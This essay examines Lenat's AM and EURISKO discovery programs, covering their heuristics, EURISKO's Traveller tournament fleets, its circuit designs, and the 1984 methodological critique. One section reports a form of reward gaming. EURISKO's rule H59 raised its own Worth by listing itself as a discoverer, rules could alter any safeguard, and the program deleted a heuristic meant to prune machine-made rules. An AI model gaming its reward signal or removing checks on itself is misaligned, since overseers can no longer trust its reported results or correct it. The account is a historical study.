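Lenat's experiments were informal. He chose the changes, ran the program, and decided what counted as a major discovery and how sensible the behavior looked. He doesn't say how many times he ran each version, and he withheld the exact figures for the Worth test because he thought they would mislead. The large effects, such as AM's failure to discover numbers without the Equality concept, probably don't depend on his judgment, but a difference between a factor of three and a factor of five might.

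Someone may yet repeat the work, since AM's source code has been recovered. In *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, White_Flame describes finding the files in a public archive of the Stanford laboratory's computer in November 2023. In the notes to the recovered code, *Douglas Lenat's AM from SAIL archives circa 1977*, the same programmer says that the latest file of concepts is much newer than the rest of the program, so a faithful rerun may require an older version of that file.

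### Compiled hindsight

AM's runs ended when it ran out of memory, but its performance had begun to decline before then. Lenat didn't think that more time or memory would have made much difference. He thought AM stopped because it had no good rules for the concepts it had invented and couldn't write any.

Twin primes, which are primes that differ by 2, such as 17 and 19, are an example of what he meant. Their definition depends on primes, which depend in turn on divisors, multiplication, addition and finally the union of sets. Lenat explained in 1982 that, going back along this chain, union was the first concept with a few rules of its own. When AM had only its most general rules to use, a much larger share of its definitions were useless, such as numbers that are both odd and even.

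AM also conjectured that 3, 5, 7 is the only set of three primes spaced two apart, but it could not explain why. Of any three whole numbers spaced two apart, one is divisible by 3, so all three can be prime only if one of them is 3 itself. People who work with whole numbers learn early on to try remainders, but AM had no rule for doing so.

AM had hardly developed the concept of a remainder either. In the May draft, Lenat blamed AM's halt in number theory on its neglect of remainders and exponentiation, and didn't mention rules. The two explanations are compatible, because better rules might have directed AM to remainders. But the earlier explanation leaves open the possibility that AM lacked a key concept, as it did without Equality.

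People can write the missing rules once they have seen the failure. When AM kept composing the operation Compose with itself, or kept finding that one combination after another with the empty set was empty, Lenat added a rule against staying with such regular behavior for too long. AM could not write such rules itself because Lenat had assumed that only he would need to, and the "if" parts of its rules were too free in form for it to analyze.

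He also saw a deeper difficulty, which he summed up by calling heuristics "compiled hindsight". Compiling a program means translating it once into a form that runs quickly. A heuristic saves work in a similar way, because someone who has tried an approach in many cases and learned when it tends to work can use that lesson without going through the cases again. For example, "try remainders" is a good rule because many people have already tried them.

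New rules are hard to form in advance because when AM opened up a new field, it had no record of successes and failures there to learn from, and exploring without good rules produced mostly failures. AM avoided this problem in its first field because Lenat had supplied rules based on mathematicians' hindsight. In 1982 he added that such rules carry over to new situations only to the extent that those situations resemble the old ones. That would explain why rules about collections worked well in early arithmetic, where AM represented numbers as bags, but badly with twin primes.

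Lenat's diagnosis is plausible, but he reached it mostly by watching AM fail. His best evidence is that adding geometry rules delayed AM's collapse in that field. He reports no similar test with number theory rules. Seven years after AM, Lenat and Brown still wrote in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* that AM seemed limited by its lack of new, field-specific heuristics, though by then they were reconsidering why the program had worked at all.

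### Intuitions and convenient falsehoods

Lenat thought AM also suffered from having no real-world situations to draw on. He had tried to provide some through the Intuitions facet, which he removed. In the seesaw simulation, AM could supply two weights and get back the tilt of the board, or supply one weight and the tilt and get back a possible second weight. After enough trials, it might guess that if x is greater than y, then y is not greater than x. Lenat hid the code from AM because it contained arithmetic, and he thought it fairer if a simulation was occasionally wrong. The simulations were also meant to help AM reject pointless combinations, because two relations with no simulation in common probably don't belong together, but they eliminated very few.

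His thesis lists more than 20 other simplifications, which he called convenient falsehoods. The table gives six of them, each with a case where it failed.

| Assumption | Where it failed |
|---|---|
| The reasons for a task don't interact | Examples of sets help in finding examples of both union and intersection. AM credited these as two separate reasons, though they are nearly the same |
| A reason's rating doesn't change | "Few examples are known" kept its rating after other tasks had found more examples |
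| No reason needs to count against a task | A rule had no way to lower a task's priority |
| Proof is dispensable | AM merged two operations because it believed that only perfect squares multiply to give a perfect square, but 2 × 8 = 16 |
| The rules contain all the common sense AM needs, so it can do without spatial visualization | AM had no diagram to suggest conjectures in geometry |
| The stock of rules need not grow much as concepts multiply | AM had only very general rules for its newest concepts |

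Lenat wrote that all these assumptions were clearly false but that none had done AM much damage. This seems fair for most of them. The mistake about perfect squares, for example, did no harm in the run where it occurred. But his claim is hard to reconcile with the assumption in the last row, which by his own account is why AM stopped. He guessed that the right ten meta-heuristics might be enough to fix the problem, and he went on to build EURISKO, a program that was supposed to write its own rules.

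## EURISKO: a program meant to write its own heuristics

Lenat was already working on EURISKO when Stanford accepted his thesis in 1976. The project was prompted by a decline in the quality of AM's new concepts. According to *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984), an article based on an interview with Lenat, the share that were any good fell from 62.5% to below 10% after AM's first 200 or so discoveries. Lenat wrote extra heuristics for AM, which raised the share slightly.

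Lenat planned to make each heuristic in EURISKO a concept, with facets and a Worth like any other, so that a rule for generalizing useful operations could also generalize useful rules. In *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search*, Lenat (1983) says his most important design decision was not to distinguish between heuristics and meta-heuristics.

### Rules in small pieces

For several years the plan failed. Lenat (1983), in *EURISKO*, recalls that the new rules were almost always useless or worse. Only two facets of each rule did anything, If and Then, and each held a block of Lisp that was often more than a page long. A small change to a page of working code usually breaks it. AM's mathematical definitions were only a few lines long and survived such changes much better. Lenat and Brown later used this contrast to explain AM's success.

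From about 1979, Lenat looked for code that many rules had in common and gave it a facet of its own. Many rules ended by printing a message, for example, so he created a facet called ThenFinallyPrint and moved the messages there. Other new facets held a quick test of whether a rule might apply (IfPotentiallyRelevant), a slower, fuller test (IfTrulyRelevant), and a check for spare time (IfEnoughTime). The average entry shrank from 60 lines of Lisp to 3. Because all the entries in a facet had the same form and purpose, the program could alter one and usually get a rule that still made sense.

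EURISKO could add new kinds of facet, which AM could not do. Lenat wrote EURISKO in RLL, a representation language he had built with Russ Greiner and Greg Harris. In RLL, every kind of facet is also a concept, with a record of which concepts can have that facet and what entries it takes. When EURISKO was designing circuits, the Parts facet grew to dozens and sometimes hundreds of entries. One rule was to propose splitting any facet with three times the average number of entries, and the program replaced Parts with separate facets for gates, wires and other components. By Lenat's count, EURISKO defined about one new kind of facet for every seven new heuristics.

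It isn't always clear whether EURISKO or a person defined a given facet. *Heuristic Search for New Microcircuit Structures* (Lenat, Sutherland and Gibbons, 1982) credits EURISKO with creating a facet called IfSimulating during the circuit work, but Lenat's 1983 paper lists IfSimulating among the concepts that people had entered by hand for an earlier project.

Each rule also carried a record of its past use. The record for H65, a rule about simulating the thermal motion of electric charges, showed 12 successes averaging 89 seconds and one failure that took 16 seconds. It also had separate tallies for some of the rule's facets. Other rules could use these records, for instance to propose generalizing anything that had often succeeded.

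### A rule that changed itself

Lenat's 1983 example of an improved rule starts with a heuristic called R26. It compares two facets that hold the same type of entry, one of which is usually less interesting than the other. If the usually duller facet of a concept A is the more interesting one, R26 creates a new concept like A and puts the duller facet's entry in the new concept's other facet. AM's second route to the primes fits this pattern. A concept's examples are usually more interesting than its non-examples, but for products of smaller numbers the non-examples are more interesting, so R26 creates a new concept with those non-examples as its examples.

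EURISKO then applied R26 to R26 itself:

1. It compared the facets IfEnoughTime and IfPotentiallyRelevant. For most rules, the check for spare time is the less interesting of the two.
2. For R26 the check mattered more than usual, because the rule applied so widely that it used up a great deal of time.
3. EURISKO created a new version, R26′, with an extra condition in IfPotentiallyRelevant. The rule now required plenty of processor time to be available before the next task.
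4. Both versions stayed in use. R26′ gained Worth while R26 lost it, and EURISKO eventually archived the original.

Taken literally, R26 should have replaced the relevance test with the time test. Lenat says the program instead added the time test to the relevance test, but he doesn't explain why.

The improvement was also modest, since R26′ does what R26 did, only less often. Lenat and colleagues found that most of EURISKO's successful new heuristics differed from the old ones in their If parts, and very few differed in their Then parts. The program was mainly learning when to use methods it already had. Sometimes it rediscovered one of Lenat's own heuristics. For example, a very general rule about facets of the same type produced the heuristic "give an operation the same input twice", which AM had used to get squaring from multiplication.

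EURISKO also learned from bad changes. It once replaced AND with OR in the quick test of a rule called H12. The new version passed that test more often but was truly relevant no more often than the original. EURISKO deleted it and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake, including one that prohibited replacing AND with OR in any If facet. It followed each of these rules only some of the time, on the assumption that most were too sweeping, and recorded the results. Two of the rules became permanent, one in altered form.

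### The Traveller tournaments

EURISKO's best-known success was in the war game Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron. Players design a fleet of futuristic ships on a budget of a trillion credits and fight other fleets. A ship has about 50 parameters and a fleet can have up to 100 ships, so nobody could try every design. Lenat had never played the game. He entered 146 concepts from its rules and left EURISKO running overnight in June 1981 to design fleets and simulate battles between them. After each battle, the program compared the two fleets, wrote rules that would have favored the winning design, and tested those rules against past battles or new fleets.

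Lenat started EURISKO with a fleet of 20 large ships, each carrying one enormous gun. Most human entrants brought similar fleets. EURISKO's final fleet had 96 ships, 75 of them slow and heavily armored, with many small missile weapons. The program's most general design rule was to choose nearly extreme values.

These ships won by outlasting the enemy. Lenat reports that in a typical battle at the national tournament in July 1981, EURISKO had 81 ships left after the first exchange of fire and its opponent had 15. After the fourth exchange, EURISKO had 46 ships left and its opponent had 1.

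The fleet also took advantage of flaws in the rules. A hit on the crew reduced its number to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO gave ships that needed 99 people a crew of 101. The first hit left 100, which was still enough. The fleet included a tiny ship, or "lifeboat", that ordinary weapons could not hit. If the fleet was losing, the lifeboat could hold the front line while the other ships withdrew for repairs, and the battle could then start again. When Lenat explained this to his opponent in the final, the opponent did a few calculations and surrendered.

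The organizers changed the rules for 1982 and prohibited repairs, but a new EURISKO fleet won the national tournament again. Most of its ships were fast and had no armor, the opposite of the 1981 design. Lenat had also won a regional tournament that February, only a couple of days after the organizers announced a dozen rule changes. He credited the general heuristics from 1981, which still applied when many of the specific designs had become illegal. This is the best evidence that EURISKO had learned something reusable, though he doesn't report a comparison run without those heuristics. According to Johnson, the organizers then told Lenat that they would end the tournaments if he entered and won in 1983, so he stopped competing.

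Lenat credited the victory about 60% to himself and 40% to EURISKO, and said neither could have won alone. Each morning he had gone through the program's output, deleting rules he thought were wrong and rewarding those he liked. His 1983 paper says EURISKO produced all the innovative designs and recognized the importance of most of them. But the 1982 paper says that Lenat noticed the lifeboat in a battle report, that EURISKO had not fully appreciated it, and that the team made sure to include one. The two papers also differ on whether he won six or seven battles in July 1981.

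Some outside evidence supports the description of the kind of fleet that won. Housman (1982), in *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications*, a draft by a tournament organizer, says that "Rocks" and nuclear missiles did best in 1981, contrary to many expectations. *The infamous Eurisko fleet from 1981*, a listing posted by collins355, describes EURISKO's 75 main ships as armored planetoids with missiles. Housman also proposed abolishing repairs and ensuring that every ship could be hit. But he doesn't name EURISKO, and he describes some of the tricks its fleet used as common practice. Lenat says a similar but less extreme fleet came second in 1981, so human players could evidently arrive at much of the same design. The 1982 fleet is harder to check. Pete, in *Eurisko and TCS*, a discussion among Traveller players, had the 1981 listing from a game magazine but could not find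 one for 1982.

### Circuits and mathematics

James Gibbons, an electrical engineer at Stanford, was building chips with transistors stacked in several layers. Hardly anyone knew how to design such circuits, so there were no expert heuristics for Lenat to copy. He thought a program that could discover its own heuristics would be most useful in a field like this.

At first, EURISKO worked with the physics of charges moving through semiconductors. It soon produced well-known devices, including the standard transistor. This didn't surprise Lenat and colleagues, because they had chosen the building blocks to make these devices easy to find. They then switched to a simpler model in which every circuit was a stack of equal-sized tiles made of five materials. A blind search through these stacks produced a design every 0.9 seconds, but almost none were useful. With about a hundred heuristics, each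 design took about 30 seconds, and six of the first twelve were valuable.

All six came from a heuristic for making structures more symmetrical. An ordinary transistor has a piece of metal on one side of a channel, and a signal in the metal lets current through. EURISKO added metal on the other side, so that a signal in either piece let current through and the device computed OR. The twelfth design was a cross-shaped device that computed both OR and NAND (true unless both inputs are true). Gibbons built it in his laboratory in April 1982, which makes it EURISKO's most solid result outside the game. But he had already come up with another of the six himself, and the paper doesn't specify whether Lenat or the program wrote the symmetry heuristic.

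The size of the improvement is uncertain. The paper gives the blind search's success rate as less than one in a billion in one place and one in 10,000 in another. The lower rate can't have come from counting successes, since a billion designs would have taken 250,000 hours and the program ran for only thousands of hours. The paper puts the rate with heuristics at one in 10, but Lenat's 1983 paper says about one plausible candidate in 500 was interesting.

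EURISKO made one discovery by accident. While altering its own code, it introduced a bug that made it treat the right edge of a design as joined, upside down, to the left edge. It then reported that a very small circuit was a flip-flop, which stores one bit. The team thought this was wrong until they realized that the circuit would work on a Möbius strip, a loop with a half twist. The circuit would have been too expensive to manufacture.

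Stefik and de Kleer (1983), in *Prospects for Expert Systems in CAD*, also say that EURISKO had discovered several novel devices. Their assessment is hardly independent, since Lenat thanks both of them for discussions of his work.

In mathematics, EURISKO started with AM's set concepts and 50 heuristics that covered most of what AM's rules had done. It repeated many of AM's results. In about 500 hours it considered another thousand concepts and found 200 of them interesting, including 11 new heuristics and 7 new kinds of facet. One heuristic was to look for a fast algorithm for an inverse operation before using the operation even once. EURISKO learned this from factoring numbers, which was much slower than multiplying them. The advice is sensible but has more to do with programming than with number theory. Lenat conceded that the program found no powerful new heuristics specific to set theory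 or number theory.

This failure matters because Lenat had blamed AM's halt on a lack of such heuristics. He suggested two explanations for it: mathematicians had left little to find in such well-explored fields, or he had organized EURISKO's mathematical knowledge too rigidly. The first explains little, because EURISKO could still have rediscovered an old rule like "try remainders", as AM had rediscovered the primes, and the rule would have been just as useful as a new one.

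### The rule that claimed credit

Lenat also gave EURISKO concepts for about 200 common Lisp functions and for parts of its own code. One of its experiments exposed a bug that slowed Interlisp's equality test, and the bug was fixed at once. EURISKO occasionally improved its own code, but many of its changes were useless or harmful.

One of the first heuristics EURISKO created, H59, soon reached a Worth of 999, almost the maximum. Lenat was excited but at first couldn't see what it did. He eventually found that whenever the program made a conjecture with a high Worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. EURISKO rewarded rules for valuable discoveries, so H59 gained Worth without discovering anything.

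This was hard to prevent, because rules had full access to EURISKO's code and could have changed any safeguard Lenat added. He finally put a small amount of code in a layer that the rest of the program could not modify. This departed from his original design, in which the program could revise even its own control structure, though by his account its attempts to do that had always caused bugs. Another heuristic called for removing all machine-created heuristics, but EURISKO removed that heuristic early on.

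Johnson describes the credit-claiming rule a little differently, saying that it looked for the concepts with the highest Worth and put its own name in the facet that recorded their creator. Lenat was probably the source of both versions. Most of what is known about EURISKO's internal workings comes from him alone, including the histories of R26 and H59, the 11 mathematical heuristics, and the division of credit for the fleets. He called his examples anecdotal, and they are selected episodes rather than complete runs. Researchers may be able to check some of them against the recovered source code.

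### From heuristics to common knowledge

In September 1984, Lenat began a very different project, called Cyc, with Mary Shepherd. They planned to write down by hand a large body of ordinary knowledge, on subjects such as time, causes, substances and intentions. In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) argued that machine learning and automatic programming had trouble scaling up because programs lacked enough knowledge of the real world.

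Lenat (1995) explained that learning takes place at the edge of what one already knows, so a program that knows little has little to build on. This was his reason for having knowledge entered by hand even though he was interested in learning. He and Shepherd aimed for about a million statements entered this way, after which the program would begin to acquire more by reading and learning.

Lenat's explanation of AM's limits had changed twice. In 1976 he thought AM mainly needed new heuristics. By 1983 he considered a representation suited to the subject even more important. Cyc was based on the idea that a learning program first needs broad knowledge, including knowledge with no obvious connection to its subject. The three explanations are compatible, and his thesis had already mentioned AM's lack of real-world situations to draw on. But he reports no experiment in which AM or EURISKO did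 better when given broad knowledge.

The Traveller work can be used to argue either that more common sense would have helped EURISKO or that it would have hurt. *One Genius' Lonely Crusade to Teach a Computer Common Sense* (2016), a magazine profile, says Lenat's morning corrections lent EURISKO a little common sense. If so, Cyc might have taken over some of his 60%. But Lenat thought EURISKO's lack of common sense had helped it, because it had few preconceptions about what a good fleet looked like. Experienced players had jeered at both of its winning fleets.

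Lenat expected to return to machine learning once Cyc knew enough. In *When Will Machines Learn?*, he half-jokingly gave the date as "September 1, 1994", ten years after Cyc began. In 2016, he was still arguing for hand-coded knowledge. He told MIT Technology Review that a program could excel at chess or Go and still be unable to hold the long conversations that people base life decisions on (*An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work*).

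## The 1984 dispute over what AM had shown

In August 1984 the journal *Artificial Intelligence* printed a 20-page critique of AM by two British computer scientists, Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna, followed directly by a reply. In *AM: A Case Study in AI Methodology*, Ritchie and Hanna (1984) granted that the program's performance was impressive, but complained that Lenat had left its techniques obscure, which made AM a poor base for further research. They thought much artificial intelligence research had the same fault, and they used AM to illustrate it.

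Lenat saw the critique long before it came out and drafted a page-by-page reply in October 1982. He wrote that looking at his seven-year-old code again "sends shivers down my spine", that he strongly agreed with the critics' moral, and that he wished they had dissected somebody else's program. He said he would answer most of their detailed questions but would not address their call for better reporting standards.

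Lenat wrote the published reply with John Seely Brown of Xerox's research center in Palo Alto. It also gives a new explanation of why AM had worked. Lenat and Brown had presented a five-page version at a conference in 1983, a year before the journal printed the two papers together.

### Was the loop really that simple?

Lenat had described AM as a loop that takes the top task from the agenda and tries to carry it out, adding, "This is the whole control structure!" Much of his argument depended on that simplicity, because if the loop was trivial, AM's achievements had to come from its rules, which he wanted to study.

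Ritchie and Hanna doubted the description. Some of the published rules, such as one beginning "After trying to...", have conditions that depend on what has already happened during the task. A rule that only inspects concepts and facets cannot check such conditions. The critics concluded that Lenat had mixed some of the rules into the code that was supposed only to run them.

In his draft, Lenat explained that AM ran the rules for a task in order and then ran them all again, keeping a detailed trace. This let a rule check that no other rule had found anything. He maintained that he had reported the control structure accurately and that only some of the rules were complicated.

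This explains how such rules could run, but it is also a partial concession to the criticism, because a second pass and a running trace are part of a control structure. They also let one rule depend on the failure of another. Lenat assumed in his model of research that when several rules apply at once, their effects add up. But if a rule runs only after others fail, deleting one of those others makes it run more often. Lenat never did the experiment of removing rules one at a time, and this dependence would have made the results harder to interpret than one might expect.

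The critics also asked where AM kept its Suggest rules. In the thesis, these rules belong to the facets of particular concepts, but according to the draft, the Lisp program kept them in one big list and ran them all together. Earlier versions had stored them in facets, and still earlier ones in subfacets. Ritchie and Hanna also noticed that a rule for judging how interesting something is amounts to a rule for filling in its Worth facet, so AM didn't need a separate class of Interest rules. Lenat agreed and said he wished he had thought of it.

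Lenat admitted to some sloppiness on these points, but he argued that the thesis couldn't have been too sloppy because the critics had guessed the right answer each time. That is fair for any one guess, but someone rebuilding AM would have to get all of them right without Lenat there to confirm them. A person who guesses right 95% of the time has about a 36% chance of making 20 guesses without a mistake.

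In the published reply, Lenat and Brown attributed some of the problems to misreading but accepted others, such as whether facets had subfacets, as real inconsistencies. They explained that AM had changed a little every day while Lenat was writing about it, and that memory shortages had forced him to reorganize its data repeatedly to save a few hundred list cells. This is plausible, since the thesis, as white-flame quotes it, gives the computer's main memory as 256k words, of which Interlisp took up 140k. Lenat himself had also disclosed some differences between the program and the thesis. For example, he wrote in a footnote that the Lisp program had a separate concept for finding examples of any concept, which the thesis otherwise treats as part of Any-concept.

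Still, the reply doesn't deal with the possibility that the thesis may combine features that no single version of AM ever had together. The program changed daily, and Lenat gathered his results over several months, but the thesis describes one AM.

### The rules in print and the rules in Lisp

The thesis lists AM's 242 rules in English, grouped by concept and purpose. Ritchie and Hanna questioned whether they existed as separate rules inside the program. Lenat replied in the draft that they had misunderstood him, but his explanation supports them. If three rules for producing examples of something worked closely together, he said, he would code them as one fairly large lump of Lisp but still print them as three. Counted as pieces of code, AM's rules numbered about 150, and some were very big. He added that people had since learned from AM and MYCIN, a program from the same period for diagnosing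 infections, why rules should be kept separate in the code as well.

Lumping matters because a lump also fixes the order in which its rules act and what they pass to one another, and the English list omits both. Lenat gave a rough count of how AM used its rules, in which each discovery drew on about two dozen rules and each rule contributed to about two dozen discoveries. Those figures imply roughly as many discoveries as rules, since R rules would make about 24R contributions and each discovery would need about 24. If the count is right, it is good evidence against the suspicion that Lenat wrote one rule for each result he wanted. But he had no record of each rule's use, so he must have estimated it.

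The list left out some of what AM did. Ritchie and Hanna asked about a remark that Lenat had attached to rule 144 as a comment. The draft says the remark describes a separate rule, which kept AM's attention on its current subject. The omission mattered because without some such preference AM would have moved between topics far more often. Lenat explained that, in the program, other rules the critics had cited were specific changes to the values of facets. He concluded that he had described the control mechanism adequately but not the rules.

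That defense covers the less important half of the thesis. The loop was supposed to be uninteresting, and the rules were the scientific content. If the published list of rules was incomplete, a reader following a printed run could not tell whether a step came from a rule on it or from something Lenat had left out.

The user may also have guided AM. Ritchie and Hanna drew attention to rule 2, which raises the priority of any task involving a concept the user has recently referred to. A knowledgeable user could therefore steer a run without ever choosing a task. Lenat also renamed AM's concepts when he recognized them. The word "Numbers" gave AM no information, but if renaming a concept counted as referring to it, rule 2 would have pushed AM toward concepts Lenat found familiar. Excluding this possibility would require a complete record of what he typed, not just a trace of the tasks and their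 results.

### Plain words for unexplained code

The criticism that most influenced later opinion was about the wording of the rules. Rule 218 applies when two expressions are "structurally similar", and rule 129 replaces a value with a "very similar" one, but neither phrase is defined. Rule 75 calls a certain kind of conjecture interesting if it is "frequently used", without giving a frequency or the size of the reward. By contrast, the rule that led AM to loosen List-equality had exact thresholds, so a programmer could rebuild it from the thesis. Rebuilding rule 218 would require deciding what "similar" means, and different decisions would produce different programs. AM's discoveries might therefore have depended mainly on procedures that Lenat never explained.

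Lenat had made matters worse by calling some of this code a "hack", which a suspicious reader could take to mean a shortcut that led AM to a result he wanted. In the draft he said that he regretted the term and had meant knowledge of how to write programs in Interlisp, nothing specific to mathematics or to AM's behavior. This account fits the appendix of rules, which says that a short note will appear wherever the translation from English into Lisp is tricky.

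But he wrote that the obscure passages were "indeed at the heart of why and how AM worked". They dealt with automatic programming, his subject before AM, and a fundamental source of AM's power was that it wrote tiny Lisp programs and tested them by running them. The thesis had presented AM as a demonstration of what heuristics could do, but six years later he was referring readers to his papers on automatic programming.

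Lenat and Brown agreed that the thesis had never explained exactly how AM decided that something was "related to" something else or happened "not very often". They said this was because the code for these tests was mostly trivial. The brief English phrases had also left out exceptions. Elsewhere in the paper, however, they said they had realized only while writing it how much heuristic knowledge was contained in the way Lenat had coded notions such as similarity, rarity and regularity.

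Trivial code can still contain a lot of knowledge. For example, a test for similarity might count the places where two Lisp expressions differ, which takes only a few lines. It works for mathematical similarity only if expressions that look alike usually mean similar things, which depends on the subject and on how the programmer has written the concepts. A critic who searched the program for a large secret procedure would have found nothing, but a colleague who wrote an equally sensible test for concepts written in another style might have ended up with a program that discovered very little.

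Ritchie and Hanna were largely right on this charge, although the hidden part was something subtler than mathematics. Lenat and Brown conceded that Lenat should have provided the code.

### Short programs and small changes

Lenat and Brown's explanation of AM's success begins with how short its definitions were. Lisp is built around functions that can call themselves, so a few lines can define most of the elementary operations on sets and numbers. In programs this short, every part does something a mathematician would recognize. Changing one part often produces another recognizable concept, as when AM loosened equality of lists into "has the same length as" by dropping the comparison of their elements. The changes Lenat and Brown had in mind included composing two functions, replacing one function with another, and removing an argument.

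A small exercise shows how this can happen. It isn't how AM found arithmetic, but it uses AM's way of representing a number, as a collection of Ts. Define an operation on two numbers, x and y, like this. If y is empty, return a starting value. Otherwise take one T away from y, work out the result for the smaller y, and then perform one more step on that result. Two starting values and three steps give six operations:

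| Starting value | Step | Operation |
|---|---|---|
| x | Add a T | x + y |
| x | Take away a T | x − y, stopping at 0 |
| x | Add x | x × (y + 1) |
| Nothing | Add a T | y |
| Nothing | Take away a T | Always 0 |
| Nothing | Add x | x × y |

Three of the six are basic operations of arithmetic, and a program that swaps one part at a time can get from addition to multiplication in two changes. Two of the others are useless. Such a program still has to choose, but it has good options to choose from.

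Some small changes gave bad results. In 1983 Lenat published a sample record for a rule that loosens predicates that are seldom true, and it lists a bad result next to the good one. The rule can also turn equality of sets into "has the same first element", which is meaningless for sets because they have no order.

Lenat and Brown thought rules for doing research were not as closely related to Lisp as mathematical concepts were, which would explain why small changes had ruined EURISKO's early, page-long rules.

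Length is probably only part of the trouble. The rule about List-equality requires a success ratio below 0.05. If "below" were changed to "above", the rule would be just as short and would still run, but it would tell the program to loosen predicates that are already satisfied fairly often. Nothing in the code would reveal the mistake. AM could evaluate a new function by running it on a few dozen examples, but to evaluate a new rule, a program has to carry out many tasks with it and check whether the work improves. If writing and testing small programs was a main source of AM's power, then rules were harder both to write and to test.

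The explanation also led Lenat and Brown to ask "where the meaning really resides" in concepts that a program discovers. They accepted that any system that wrote enough short Lisp functions would produce some that an observer could interpret as equally sophisticated mathematics. Critics have used this to argue that Lenat read too much into AM's output. Lenat and Brown thought it was worth knowing that so many short programs were meaningful, and proposed looking for other languages with the same property.

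Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, argued that Lenat supplied the link between a bag of Ts and the whole class of collections of that size when he named AM's concept "Numbers". This is right about what AM represented, but the name can't have been the only source of meaning. AM went on to define addition and multiplication on these bags, and the results agreed with ordinary arithmetic regardless of the name.

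### Lisp, mathematics or search

If Lenat and Brown were right, it is still unclear what AM was evidence about.

A vocabulary of small parts that fit together in many ways seems to matter, rather than Lisp in particular. The pattern in the table works in any programming language that lets a function call itself, and its six versions would look much alike in most of them. In machine code, the same operations would need longer sequences of instructions to move data, and a random change would usually break them. EURISKO also supports this view, since the small facets that made its rules easier to alter still contained Lisp.

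Lenat and Brown's contrast between mathematics and heuristics is suggestive, but the mathematical definitions were short and the rules were long, so the contrast doesn't separate the effect of subject from that of length. Doing so would also require long mathematical programs and short rules. EURISKO's rules were short, and altered versions of them usually made sense, so length must account for some of the difference. But EURISKO still found no powerful new rules for number theory, which suggests that a good representation doesn't by itself lead to good discoveries.

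AM learned about a concept by running its definition on examples, a method that suits finite sets and whole numbers. The method can't fully test the usual definition of a continuous function, which makes a claim about every positive distance, because no program can try them all. So even if AM succeeded because Lisp fits mathematics well, the evidence covers only the part of mathematics whose definitions a program can run.

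Tom Dietterich, a machine learning researcher at Oregon State University, suggested that neither the rules nor the representation had mattered much. In *Lenat's AM program*, a message to an electronic mailing list, Dietterich (1987) proposed that AM's methods of making concepts generated a space dense in interesting ones. If so, a program could apply the methods blindly, with no rules to guide it, and the computation needed would grow only polynomially, as some fixed power of the size of the problem. Exponential growth would soon make the search impractical. Any other representation of the concepts would work as well, because AM rarely altered the inside of a definition.

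Dietterich's evidence was a program by Weimin Shen, a student at Carnegie Mellon University. Shen had devised a set of operators that did not change the internal code of any starting concept. Applied by brute force, they found addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, doubling, halving, squaring, square roots, exponentiation, iterated exponentiation and logarithms.

Much of AM's record fits Dietterich's claim that it seldom edited a definition. AM got squaring by giving multiplication the same number twice. In Haase's account, it reached the primes by finding that some factorizations, though not most, are pairs, and defining the overlap as a new concept. It reached Goldbach's conjecture by restricting addition to primes. All three steps used existing concepts without examining or changing their definitions. But the step from equality to "same length" did edit a definition, and when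 Lenat removed Equality, AM never reached numbers. So Dietterich could be right, and Lenat and Brown could also be right that AM couldn't have managed without such edits.

Shen's result also has limits. The list contains operations but no primes or conjectures, and Shen already knew which concepts AM had found when he chose the operators. Lenat had faced the same difficulty when he chose his rules.

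The computation needed for blind search also grows quickly when a program builds on its own inventions. Haase pointed out that the number of possible new concepts is polynomial only while a program combines the ones it started with, and grows exponentially with each round once the new concepts are combined too. AM's 115 starting concepts form 13,225 ordered pairs, which a computer can easily list. If every pair gave a new concept, there would be 13,340 concepts and about 178 million pairs in the next round. AM needed several rounds to get from sets to primes. Even in a dense space, a program has to decide which results to build on, unless it has very few operators.

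Lenat's own tests don't settle the matter. Even when he had AM pick tasks at random from the whole agenda, its rules had proposed every task. He also reported the slowdown as a single figure, which isn't enough to tell whether it grows polynomially or exponentially as discoveries get further from the starting concepts.

### A control experiment

To test this directly, an experimenter would write AM's starting concepts in several forms, such as short Lisp functions that call themselves, a language of loops and assignments, and something close to machine code. The experimenter would then make random changes to each and count how many of the altered programs still ran, how many computed something different from the original, and how many a mathematician thought worth studying. The mathematician would not know which form a concept came from. A second part would keep the definitions in Lisp and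 compare AM's rules with blind search.

| Explanation | Definitions in a less compact form | Blind search in place of rules |
|---|---|---|
| The rules did the work (Lenat in 1976) | Little change, once someone adapts the rules to the new form | Hopelessly slow |
| Lisp fits elementary mathematics (Lenat and Brown) | Far fewer meaningful concepts | Many meaningful concepts, mixed with a great deal of rubbish |
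| The space is dense (Dietterich) | Little change | Slower, but manageable |

The first comparison is easy to get wrong. Someone who translates AM's definitions from Lisp into another language will probably keep the same division into small functions, and so preserve the property being tested. If the translation did as well as the original, that would cast doubt on the special role of Lisp but not on Lenat and Brown's broader claim. The size of a change is also hard to compare across languages, because one symbol in a terse language can be equivalent to several lines in another. Repeating the experiment with several sizes of change would help.

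Even a clear result would cover only part of what AM did. Counting worthwhile variants measures how good the raw material is, but not how well AM recognized a good concept, which was the ability Lenat had set out to give it.

### Reporting and follow-up

Cambridge University Press reprinted Ritchie and Hanna's paper in 1990 in a collection on the foundations of artificial intelligence. Ritchie returned to the subject in *Learning from AM* (1991), which came out as a book chapter in 1994. Ritchie recalled that AM had seemed to give a very positive answer to the old question of whether computers can make original discoveries. Yet very little work had built on it apart from EURISKO. Ritchie thought there were general lessons about method in why AM had looked so astonishing and why others found it so hard to repeat or extend.

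Describing AM's rules in vague English may have made the program look more intelligent, and it also left out details another programmer would have needed to reproduce it. Someone who reads that AM looks for "structurally similar" expressions naturally imagines something like a mathematician's sense of similarity, but the Lisp code was probably much cruder.

In his thesis, Lenat named the computer and the four files where AM was stored, and invited anyone who wanted to "steal AM" to take all four. White_Flame recounts that this passage led to the recovery of the files. In 1976, however, the offer was useful only to people with access to that machine. Lenat said in later decades that he had kept no copy, and the archived files stayed behind a password until his death. Stanford's library also holds a printout from December 1975, which it catalogs as *AM coding in Interlisp*.

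Researchers could now use the code to check some of the 1984 charges, including those about how the main loop ran its rules and what "similar" meant. But White_Flame describes the programs as dense and often uncommented, so publishing them would not have made them easy to understand. Another programmer has run EURISKO in a modern version of Interlisp with almost no changes. If someone can do the same for AM, researchers will be able to remove its rules one at a time.

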